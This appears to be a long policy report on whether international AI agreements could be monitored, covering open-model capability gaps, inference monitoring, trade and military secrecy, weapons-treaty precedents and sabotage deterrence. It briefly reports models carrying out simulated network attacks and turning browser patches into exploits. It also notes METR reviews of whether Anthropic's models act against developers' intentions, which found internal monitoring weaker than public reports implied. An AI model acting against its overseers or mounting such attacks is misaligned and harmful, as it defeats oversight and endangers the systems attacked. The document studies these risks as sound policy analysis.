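The leading open-weight models of 2026 are mostly Chinese, and how far they trail the best closed models depends on the test. In May, Epoch AI used an index combining many tests to estimate that the gap had averaged four months since January. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

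Hacking ability matters more to a monitor than average ability does. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared Zhipu's GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

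AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. Kimi K3 did not repeat it, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models. But Ruberry reports that by the end of September, Anthropic was warning that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. Anthropic has never offered its Mythos models to the general public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* similarly puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

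If these gaps hold, an ability that only closed models have today will probably be available to download within four to ten months. At 3x a year, the slowest of the main rates of progress, it takes about a year for a 10^26 FLOP training run to become small enough to avoid detection by satellite. On those figures, abilities spread sooner through published models than through secret training.

An open-weight release is a public act by a known company, and a government could forbid it in advance. Little can be done afterwards. AISI points out that the developer can no longer withdraw the model, ban a user or stop anyone from removing the safeguards, and that people can run copies where no one is monitoring. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models reportedly did not cover open ones as of August (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier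 on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

### What monitoring inference would take

If a dangerous model already exists, monitors have to watch its use. According to Barnett, they could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or automating AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. Either approach would require them to supervise even small clusters, including any that could run the dangerous model.

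Monitoring where models run would involve far more sites than monitoring training. If each of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips matched an H100, together they could form about 700 clusters large enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days, or about 1.26 million clusters of 16 chips, each able to run a one-terabyte model. The real numbers are smaller because most chips are in large data centres. But the owners of small clusters include universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses, and including gaming cards would add millions of households.

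Governments could monitor much of how models are used through the companies that run them for others. Developers of closed models already scan requests and ban users, and a government could require the same of companies that host open-weight models. Some of these hosts are large. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* reports that one of them, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. Anyone trying to hide would avoid such hosts and buy or rent chips directly, so this monitoring would mostly catch careless users.

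To detect forbidden work, a person or a program also has to read what users type, which may reveal more than anything an inspector would learn from a training run. In its September report, Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed user requests on to Claude. Among those requests, it found surveillance footage from a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military, and working passwords for a Russian government database. A state that let a rival monitor its inference could expect to reveal similar things every day.

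### How much can a small site do?

The strongest reason for optimism is that some uses of AI need a lot of computing even after training. Barnett allows that if a model becomes dangerous only when it reasons at great length, it may be feasible to run that reasoning only on large clusters that are already monitored. The same would apply to a state that wanted to run millions of copies at once.

The size of such a site can be estimated roughly from the number of copies one chip can run. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP for each weight in use. If a model uses 30 billion weights per token and each copy writes 50 tokens a second, one copy needs 3 x 10^12 FLOP per second. Chips are less efficient at writing text than at training because much of the time goes to moving data from memory. If an H100 runs at a quarter of its training speed, it performs 10^14 FLOP per second, enough for about 33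 copies.

A thousand copies would then need 30 H100s. A million would need 30,000, which draw at least 30 megawatts and should be visible to satellites. But a site just below the satellite detection limit of 10,000 H100s could run about 330,000 copies, about as many as a large company has employees. If better methods keep cutting the computing needed to a third each year, a million copies would fit below that limit in about a year. Larger models or longer documents would raise the number of chips needed, perhaps several-fold.

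Many dangerous uses don't need nearly that scale. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, $1,000 would rent 16 of them for less than a day. One attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although neither model completed the attack.

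## How does commercial rivalry get in the way?

Private companies build the most capable known models, so a state that accepted international monitoring would mostly be letting inspectors into businesses. Those businesses spend heavily to find out what works. Inspectors would be well placed to learn the results, and a competitor who learned them could avoid much of that expense.

### What an inspector could give away

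Nearly everything that would help a monitor would also help a competitor.

| Evidence | What a monitor learns | What a competitor gains |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | The largest run the owner could attempt | The likely size of the company's next model |
| Customers' workloads | Whether a customer is training a large model | A list of customers and what they are building |
| Training code and settings | How much compute a run used, and for what | Methods that make training cheaper |
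| Sources of training data | Whether a model learned from forbidden material | Where to find or buy the same data |
| Scores of unreleased models | How close a dangerous ability is | Where the company leads, and what it may launch next |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes the general fear that competitors will obtain the core insights behind a company's advantage.

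Some of this evidence is fairly harmless. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for them to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total nears a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. But the total wouldn't show what the customer was doing, and a customer could stay below the warning level by splitting the work among several cloud companies. The check also wouldn't cover companies that own their chips.

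Better evidence tends to be more valuable to competitors because an explanation of a result also helps others repeat it. Suppose inspectors suspect that a company gained a new AI capability through a secret training run above the threshold, and the company replies that it found a better method. The most convincing proof would be the method itself. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its Mythos Preview model. It said that people, not AI, had made the advances behind the model, and that its most direct evidence for this was also the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

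A leak would damage the monitoring system as well as the company. If the leaked method cut the compute needed to a third, a competitor planning a $300 million training run would save $200 million. A run that used to need 29,000 H100s would need about 9,700, which is just below the size that satellites can reliably find.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

A 2026 study of Anthropic shows how much one AI company was willing to share with an outsider. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the data it received included measurements from several stages of training, the compute used in each area, test scores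 for internal models and forecasts for a future one.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

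The published evidence is much weaker. METR's main analysis of test scores put the speed-up at 1.9x, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about test difficulty gave figures from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lorica notes that the figure fell to 1.4x when the analysis included other companies' models. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

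Evidence about unreleased models is useful for monitoring but commercially sensitive. Including Anthropic's internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Mowshowitz thinks it also rules out the argument, which public models alone would allow, that Anthropic made one jump and then continued at its old pace. But a competitor would very much like to know how good those models are and when Anthropic's staff started using them.

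METR's access did correct the public record in places. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double, while the confidential version allowed that it might be more. According to Brinsa, METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

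METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that outsiders couldn't see. The review also found that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had since appeared. The report alone would probably not have persuaded it.

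Private evidence can also make a company look worse. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the danger of Anthropic's models acting against their developers' intentions. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

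How much a company redacts seems to depend on what it is asked. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR assess whether AI agents inside their companies might act without permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Evidence that a model misbehaves may embarrass its developer, but it doesn't help anyone train a better model. Under an agreement to limit training, inspectors would often ask for evidence of how a company is improving its models, which would help others train better ones.

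### A trusted evaluator is not a rival state

A company will apparently show a great deal to an outsider it trusts if it controls what gets published. By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, while Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic was much less willing to share the evidence more widely. In November, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked the company for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and described the redactions as a trade-off that Anthropic is still assessing.

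Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity justified not publishing the material, but didn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it private. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. Members of a parliamentary committee might be worse than inspectors at keeping technical secrets. But this committee belonged to the parliament of a close American ally, and a Chinese ministry could expect to receive much less.

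This case is a limited guide to monitoring between states. METR doesn't build models that compete with Anthropic's, but a rival government would have domestic companies that do, and would be tempted to pass on what its inspectors saw. Anthropic also chose its evaluator and could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and it neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. It also wasn't looking for a hidden training run, so its work provides little evidence about whether this kind of access would expose cheating.

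Companies can also refuse voluntary inspections. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

Even an honest inspector could leak secrets if it were hacked. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near misses. An international inspectorate that held every leading developer's secrets would attract much more capable attackers.

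### What companies disclose on their own

Monitors would need to learn less from inspections if companies published more, but disclosure has recently declined. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about how they build their models and how people use them. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition. Part of that fall reflects changes to the index, because the researchers had revised some of the questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek.

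Companies revealed less about training data and training compute than about most other subjects, and monitors of training would want to know about both. xAI, which is competing to build the most capable model, scored 14 for transparency, while IBM scored 95. IBM's score suggests that openness is possible for a company that isn't in that competition.

Chipmakers worry more about losing customers than about losing secrets. As introduced in Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would allow advanced chips to be exported only if they had a means of verifying their location, and would make sellers report diverted chips. That July, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded in a company post that Nvidia's chips had no back doors or kill switches and should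 not have any. He did not object to optional software under the owner's control, and in December 2025 Nvidia announced such software, which can report where a customer's chips are. Honest customers may find it useful, but a smuggler would not install it.

If only one chipmaker accepted compulsory tracking, it could lose sales to its competitors. A rule covering every American chipmaker would remove that disadvantage among American firms, but it would give Chinese buyers another reason to choose Huawei.

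### How chemical inspectors protect trade secrets

Chemical companies also have secrets to protect, yet they have admitted international inspectors since 1997. Some ingredients of chemical weapons are also used in products such as pesticides and inks, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects private plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Before the pandemic, it made 241 of these inspections a year, choosing from roughly 5,000 plants.

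Under a system called managed access, the government of the inspected country can limit what inspectors see to protect a company's secrets. It can remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also have samples tested only for the presence of chemicals on the treaty's lists, and let inspectors choose some of the buildings to enter instead of opening all of them. In return, a government that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern by other means. Governments can also reject individual inspectors in advance, which would help a company worried about a particular person's ties to a competitor.

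The treaty sets out these measures in its rules for challenge inspections, which a member can demand at short notice if it suspects another of cheating. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, and the routine inspections have mostly been of companies with no violations to hide. This is good evidence that companies can tolerate inspections that protect their secrets, but weak evidence that such inspections would catch a determined government. Even with these protections, the US Senate approved the treaty only on condition that no samples collected in the United States were sent to foreign laboratories.

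The system works because inspectors can usually get their answer without learning the secret. They can confirm that a tank contains none of the listed chemicals without learning how the company makes its product cheaply. They could likewise count the chips in an AI data centre with every screen switched off. But if they need to know what the chips are computing, the best evidence is the code and data, which are the trade secret. The company could not hide these from inspectors without hiding the evidence, unless special hardware or cryptography could do the checking.

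Software secrets are also easier to carry away. A competitor who learns the layout of a chemical plant still has to build one, which takes years. An inspector could remember the main idea behind a new training method, or leave with all the code on a memory card.

The OPCW's pace of inspection would also be much too slow for AI. If it picked plants at random, each would have about a 5% chance of being inspected in any year, and about a 1.3% chance during the 100 days of a large training run.

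### Why a company might agree

American chemical manufacturers lobbied for the United States to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because members had to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out. The industry estimated that staying out could cost it as much as $600 million a year in exports. An AI agreement could create a similar incentive if members sold advanced chips, or opened their markets, only to companies that accepted inspection.

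AI companies might also want proof that their competitors are following the same rules. Harack argues that safety rules can't keep competition fair unless someone can show that nobody is secretly breaking them. White notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and later proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. A company that slowed down alone would lose its lead, so one that sincerely wants to slow down has good reason to want its competitors inspected. A company without that concern might still support inspections if it was ahead and the rules would protect its lead.

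Anthropic says the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But when a company picks its own evaluator, its competitors get limited reassurance.

Other benefits don't depend on what competitors do. Harack suggests that a single verification system could show compliance with company standards, national laws and international agreements, which would save money for a developer already subject to rules in Europe and several American states. It could also reassure customers about how a company handles their data. Harack also argues, using Chernobyl as a comparison, that one company's disaster could bring down the whole industry. This gives even a careful developer an interest in how careless ones behave.

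These benefits have to outweigh the risk to a company's secrets, and cheaper training makes that less likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company would gain $1 billion if its competitors kept to the rules, and that monitoring has an 80% chance of ensuring they do. The company should then accept an expected loss of up to $800 million from leaks. If training becomes so cheap that many competitors can work unnoticed, and the chance falls to 20%, it should accept no more than $200 million. The largest companies would face this problem first, because inspectors would still be visiting their data centres after smaller competitors had become too hard to detect.

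## How does national security secrecy get in the way?

Governments, like companies, worry about helping a competitor, but they worry even more that inspectors will help an enemy attack them. Yet an agreement between rivals could hardly exempt armed forces and intelligence agencies, because a government that wanted to break the rules could then train its model there.

### What governments fear from inspections

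Inspectors who check a military data centre have to know where it is. They would also see its power supply and cooling, and an attacker with that information could shut the site down by destroying the substation or the chillers. From the chip count, a rival could estimate roughly how much AI the armed forces could run in a war. A full declaration of military AI sites would therefore also be a list of targets. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between transparency and security.

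Governments have dealt with some of these secrecy problems before. In September 2000, Donald Mahley, the chief US negotiator on chemical and biological weapons, told Congress that chemical weapons inspectors had visited both Defense Department sites and private firms without the country losing any sensitive secrets. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) quotes his testimony. But the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons, so it had less to protect than it would in a data centre that its forces depended on.

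Monitoring equipment raises a separate worry because it would stay in the building after inspectors left. A sensor or chip that reports to a foreign government might report more than the agreement allows, or let that government switch the site off. A Chinese regulator raised this fear in July 2025, when it questioned Nvidia about alleged back doors in the H20 chip. The regulator offered no public evidence, but Nvidia could not prove its denial, since nobody can check tens of billions of transistors by looking at them. The suspicion had some basis, because Congress was then considering compulsory location checks for exported chips. China could reasonably regard American verification equipment as surveillance.

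The Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory, dealt with a similar fear. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the observed country may search the plane beforehand to confirm that it carries only the agreed sensors, or provide its own plane. A state could also take apart a sample of monitoring devices, or build them to a shared design, but the other side would then worry about tampering. Both sides would find a camera much easier to trust than a chip.

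Governments also fear that working together on monitoring would help a rival catch up. Bucknall and colleagues consider this risk for joint research on AI safety. A method that makes models safer can also make them more capable, as happened with training on human feedback, and the country that is behind may gain more. A partner could also plant a back door in software that both sides use. Bucknall and colleagues still conclude that verification research may be one of the better subjects for rivals to work on together.

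### Knowledge and evidence

A state can refuse to share its knowledge of how to build AI and still share evidence that it is keeping to an agreement. The knowledge includes training code, chip designs and methods for preparing data. The evidence might come from a count of chips, a record of electricity use or a visit to a building.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. They learned how large the explosion was, and neither government had to hand over a warhead design. Bucknall and colleagues say that the work helped the two sides make progress on arms control.

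Rivals occasionally share knowledge as well. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries were safer if neither had an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

A refusal to share knowledge doesn't rule out monitoring, but it is hard to monitor without sharing knowledge when the best evidence is the training code. Companies have the same problem. For armed forces, some evidence is dangerous to reveal even though it teaches nobody how to build anything. For example, a general might guard the address of a data centre more closely than the code.

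### Leaving the military out

Lawmakers have so far avoided the problem by exempting military AI. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. The preamble explains that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Most of these states are military allies, yet they did not give a common regulator authority over their military AI.

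A domestic law that exempts national security work can still do a lot of good, but a treaty between rivals with the same exemption might do very little, because a government could move a forbidden training run from a company to its defence ministry, where inspectors would have no right to go. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such exemption.

### The failed protocol on biological weapons

The clearest case of secrecy helping to defeat an inspection system is the attempt to add one to the Biological Weapons Convention. The 1972 treaty bans a whole class of weapons but has no system for checking compliance. Revelations about secret programmes in Iraq and the Soviet Union persuaded its members to negotiate a protocol that would create one, and talks began in 1995. By 2001, the Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise.

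*Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) describes what the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention would have required. Each country would first have declared its past offensive and defensive programmes, and then declared every year its biodefence work, its laboratories for the most dangerous organisms and certain production plants. A new international organisation would have made at most 120 randomly chosen visits a year, with no more than seven in any one country. It could also have investigated suspected violations at a facility or in the field, although the negotiators never fully settled who could authorise or block an investigation.

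The random visits would have been light. Pearson and colleagues describe teams of up to four people staying for up to two days. They assumed that countries would declare about 2,500 facilities worldwide, so 120 visits a year would have reached just under 5% of them, about the same rate as the OPCW's inspections of chemical plants.

On 25 July 2001, Mahley told the negotiators in Geneva that the United States could not accept the draft biological weapons protocol, even with changes. He argued that it would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk". The State Department published his statement in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001).

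He argued largely by comparison with chemical weapons. A limited number of plants make the ingredients for those weapons, and they use recognisable equipment, so the Chemical Weapons Convention could require countries to declare them all. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be converted to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of potentially relevant sites, possibly tens of thousands, and they opened, closed and moved too often for any list to stay accurate.

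If the protocol made countries declare all their biodefence work, meaning research into protection against biological attack, they would expose their weaknesses to an attacker. But if it allowed exceptions, a country could use them to hide a weapons programme. The United States had the most to lose because it had the largest declared biodefence programme of any country at the talks.

Mahley also worried that visits could expose companies' secrets. A visitor could work out the size of a firm's market from a plant's capacity, or learn from the plant's layout why it was efficient. A firm that used its right to conceal things might look guilty, and might then have to reveal its secrets to clear its name.

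Pearson and colleagues, three British academics who had followed the talks closely, published a point-by-point reply.

| US objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| No list of relevant sites could be complete | The protocol covered only the most relevant ones, perhaps 30 to 50 in Canada and 40 in Italy |
| Declaring biodefence work would either expose secrets or leave gaps for cheats | Other countries with such programmes accepted the terms, and the United States had itself asked for the gaps |
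| Visits would endanger military and business secrets | Countries had reported on 11 practice visits, two of them to biodefence sites, and found minimal risk |
| Visits would almost never expose a guilty site | A cheat could not be certain of that, and without the protocol there would be no visits at all |

They also pointed out that American food and drug regulators already made about 22,000 inspections a year, so seven more visits would hardly burden industry. Only ten months earlier, Mahley had told Congress he was confident that secrets could be protected in biology as well as in chemistry.

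The reply is convincing about business secrets but less so about cheating. The practice visits are decent evidence that a company can show visitors round without giving away much confidential information, though those visitors were not trying to steal any. A short list of the most relevant sites keeps visits manageable, but it leaves out thousands of other sites, and a violator would choose one of those. The American review concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give useful, accurate or complete information. If that was right, no compromise between openness and secrecy could have saved the protocol.

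A less flattering explanation, from Zanders and colleagues, is that the United States did not want outsiders to examine its secret biodefence projects, whose legality under the treaty was doubtful. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government is protecting a real secret or avoiding embarrassment.

### Would the talks have succeeded without the American refusal?

*United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) reported that day that about fifty countries, nearly all of those taking part, had backed finishing the negotiations based on the compromise text. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, reported that an official close to the talks described the United States as the only country that did not support the protocol. Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the previous administration would probably have rejected it too. Elisa Harris,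 who had coordinated that administration's biological weapons policy, replied that the administration would have "embraced" the protocol.

Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have failed anyway. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks. Iran would not sign without changes to export controls. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse any investigation on grounds of national security, which a violator could use whenever it was about to be caught. Ward had been deputy head of the American delegation until that February and had an interest in spreading the blame, but the other countries had put many of their demands in writing. Several of them might have given way at the last moment, as countries often do, but the American refusal ended the talks before anyone could find out.

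In December 2001, two hours before a review conference was due to close, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate to negotiate. The conference broke up without a final declaration. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, Dando and Whitby (2025) found it hard not to conclude that two decades had been wasted.

Mahley's comparison also applies to AI. As long as a dangerous model takes 29,000 H100s to train, AI resembles the chemical industry, with a limited number of recognisable sites that governments can list and visit. If training the same model takes 290, AI starts to resemble biology, and a government could raise almost the same objections he did: that inspectors can't list the relevant sites, that visiting a sample of them would miss the cheats, and that the visits would expose secrets for no benefit. The main difference is that laboratories can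 grow microbes but can't make AI chips. While a few factories make nearly all the chips, inspectors can count them, an option they never had in biology.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two leading AI powers talked about AI repeatedly in 2026, and reached agreements that need no inspectors.

On 20 September, four days before Xi Jinping arrived at the White House, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. At the summit, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

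The US and Chinese governments announced on 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI incidents, and they scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) noted that China's one-page statement gave few details. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

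An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an AI system in one country accidentally attacked computers in the other. But it provides very little monitoring. Each government decides what to report, and does so after something has gone wrong, so a secret training run that went smoothly would not be reported.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

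The missing text matters because Bessent's spoken version is ambiguous. In remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first applied the rule to "any military decisions" and then, in the same sentence, to "major military actions". An AI system that picks targets for a single drone might violate the first version but not the second. Either version would be very hard to check, since a weapon that waits for a person's approval may differ from one that doesn't by only a few lines of software. President Biden and Xi made a similar promise about nuclear weapons in November 2024, also without any means of checking it.

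### What they have withheld

Meanwhile, both governments were tightening their control of the technology. In September, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks, although Beijing wanted to reopen those controls most. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers were ordering few of them while China built up its own chip industry.

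China proposed controls of its own on 16 October. Its draft list covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use one through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt.

In December 2025, the United States also launched Pax Silica with its partners, a declaration on securing the AI supply chain from minerals to finished chips. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign, and China is not a member.

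Most of these measures restrict knowledge and equipment. A government could keep all of them and still let inspectors count its chips, but they make the counting harder. Chip tracking works best when everyone buys from the same few factories. If China makes more of its own chips, the companies and governments in Pax Silica will know less about how many it has, and an agreement would need inspectors in Chinese chip factories too. An inspector who takes home technical details of a cluster might also break either side's export laws, so an agreement would need exemptions for inspectors.

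A government that has spent years telling its officials to keep AI technology away from a rival will find it awkward to invite that rival's inspectors in. But the United States and the Soviet Union restricted trade in technology throughout the Cold War and still exchanged inspectors in its final years.

### Watching without permission

States can also spy on each other without any agreement, as they already do. Satellites probably miss AI sites that draw less than about 10 megawatts, and they reveal little about what happens inside larger ones. A government would therefore also need informants, intercepted messages and hacked computers.

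Biological weapons offer a fair test of this approach, because for decades outsiders had little else to rely on. In 1979, anthrax escaped from an illegal Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and caused an outbreak of disease. Other countries learned of the outbreak, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Outsiders had intelligence of a possible violation but could not settle the matter in the 13 years before President Boris Yeltsin admitted, in 1992, to offensive biological weapons work in the city.

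It also produced a false alarm about Iraq. In November 2001, the United States formally accused Iraq and five other countries of maintaining offensive biological weapons programmes. Iraq replied that it had ended its programme in 1991. That date was probably wrong, but Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, and the mistaken belief that it still had them helped start the 2003 war. Pearson and colleagues had warned that without declarations and visits, governments would have to rely on press reports and worst-case intelligence estimates.

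A government that publishes proof that another state cheated may expose the agent or the hacked computer that supplied it. Ward describes this problem in the talks on the biological weapons protocol. Some countries proposed that anyone who refused to export sensitive equipment should have to justify the decision to a panel of experts. Western governments objected that they would have to hand over intelligence and reveal how they had obtained it. Russia wanted to bar evidence from defectors. A state might therefore be certain that a rival was training a forbidden model and still be unable to convince its allies.

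### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a system that would rely on intelligence gathering instead of inspectors. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

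If one state tried aggressively to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly interfering with its training runs, then openly attack its computers or power supply, and bomb its data centres if nothing else worked. Every state would expect this, so none would try. The authors believe the great powers are already roughly in this position, because AI projects are so easy to spy on and disrupt.

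The proposal avoids the hardest problem with inspections, getting a rival to consent. But a state can only sabotage a project it has found and recognised as dangerous. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that AI progress is much harder to observe than a nuclear attack. Radar and satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but a new training method could make a secret project far more dangerous without changing anything a satellite can see.

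Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence doesn't require perfect visibility. A leading project needs large data centres and many employees, and a capable intelligence service can get at the employees' phones and messages.

This is a reasonable answer for today's leading companies, whose staff talk constantly on ordinary devices. But stealing the messages is easier than judging what they mean. Even METR, which had Anthropic's help, could only estimate a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign agency would usually have less information and face a rival trying to mislead it.

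The reply also gets weaker as training gets cheaper. A project that needs 290 chips can run with a small staff in an ordinary building, so fewer people can leak and there is less to see. Sabotage would also achieve less, because the developer could start again elsewhere, and destroying the chips would not destroy copies of a finished model.

False alarms are a more serious problem here than under an inspection agreement, because the penalty is an attack. The earlier condition for deterrence, (p − f)L > (1 − p)G, becomes harder to meet as f, the chance of a false alarm, rises. Suppose a state's rivals have a 60% chance of stopping a real bid for dominance, and the state has as much to lose from sabotage as it has to gain from success. If the rivals never attack by mistake, the expected loss of 0.6 exceeds the expected gain of 0.4, and the threat works. If there is a 30% chance that they will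 attack a state that is not making a bid, the left side falls to 0.3, which is less than 0.4. The threat then fails because restraint no longer reduces the risk of attack enough. These figures are invented, but the Iraqi case suggests that the chance of a false alarm can be far from zero.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise that a state might attack a rival because of a misunderstanding, and they recommend more transparency between rivals to prevent this. But if a state announces that it is willing to sabotage foreign data centres, every other government has a strong reason not to disclose where its own are.

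## Can compliance be checked without revealing secrets?

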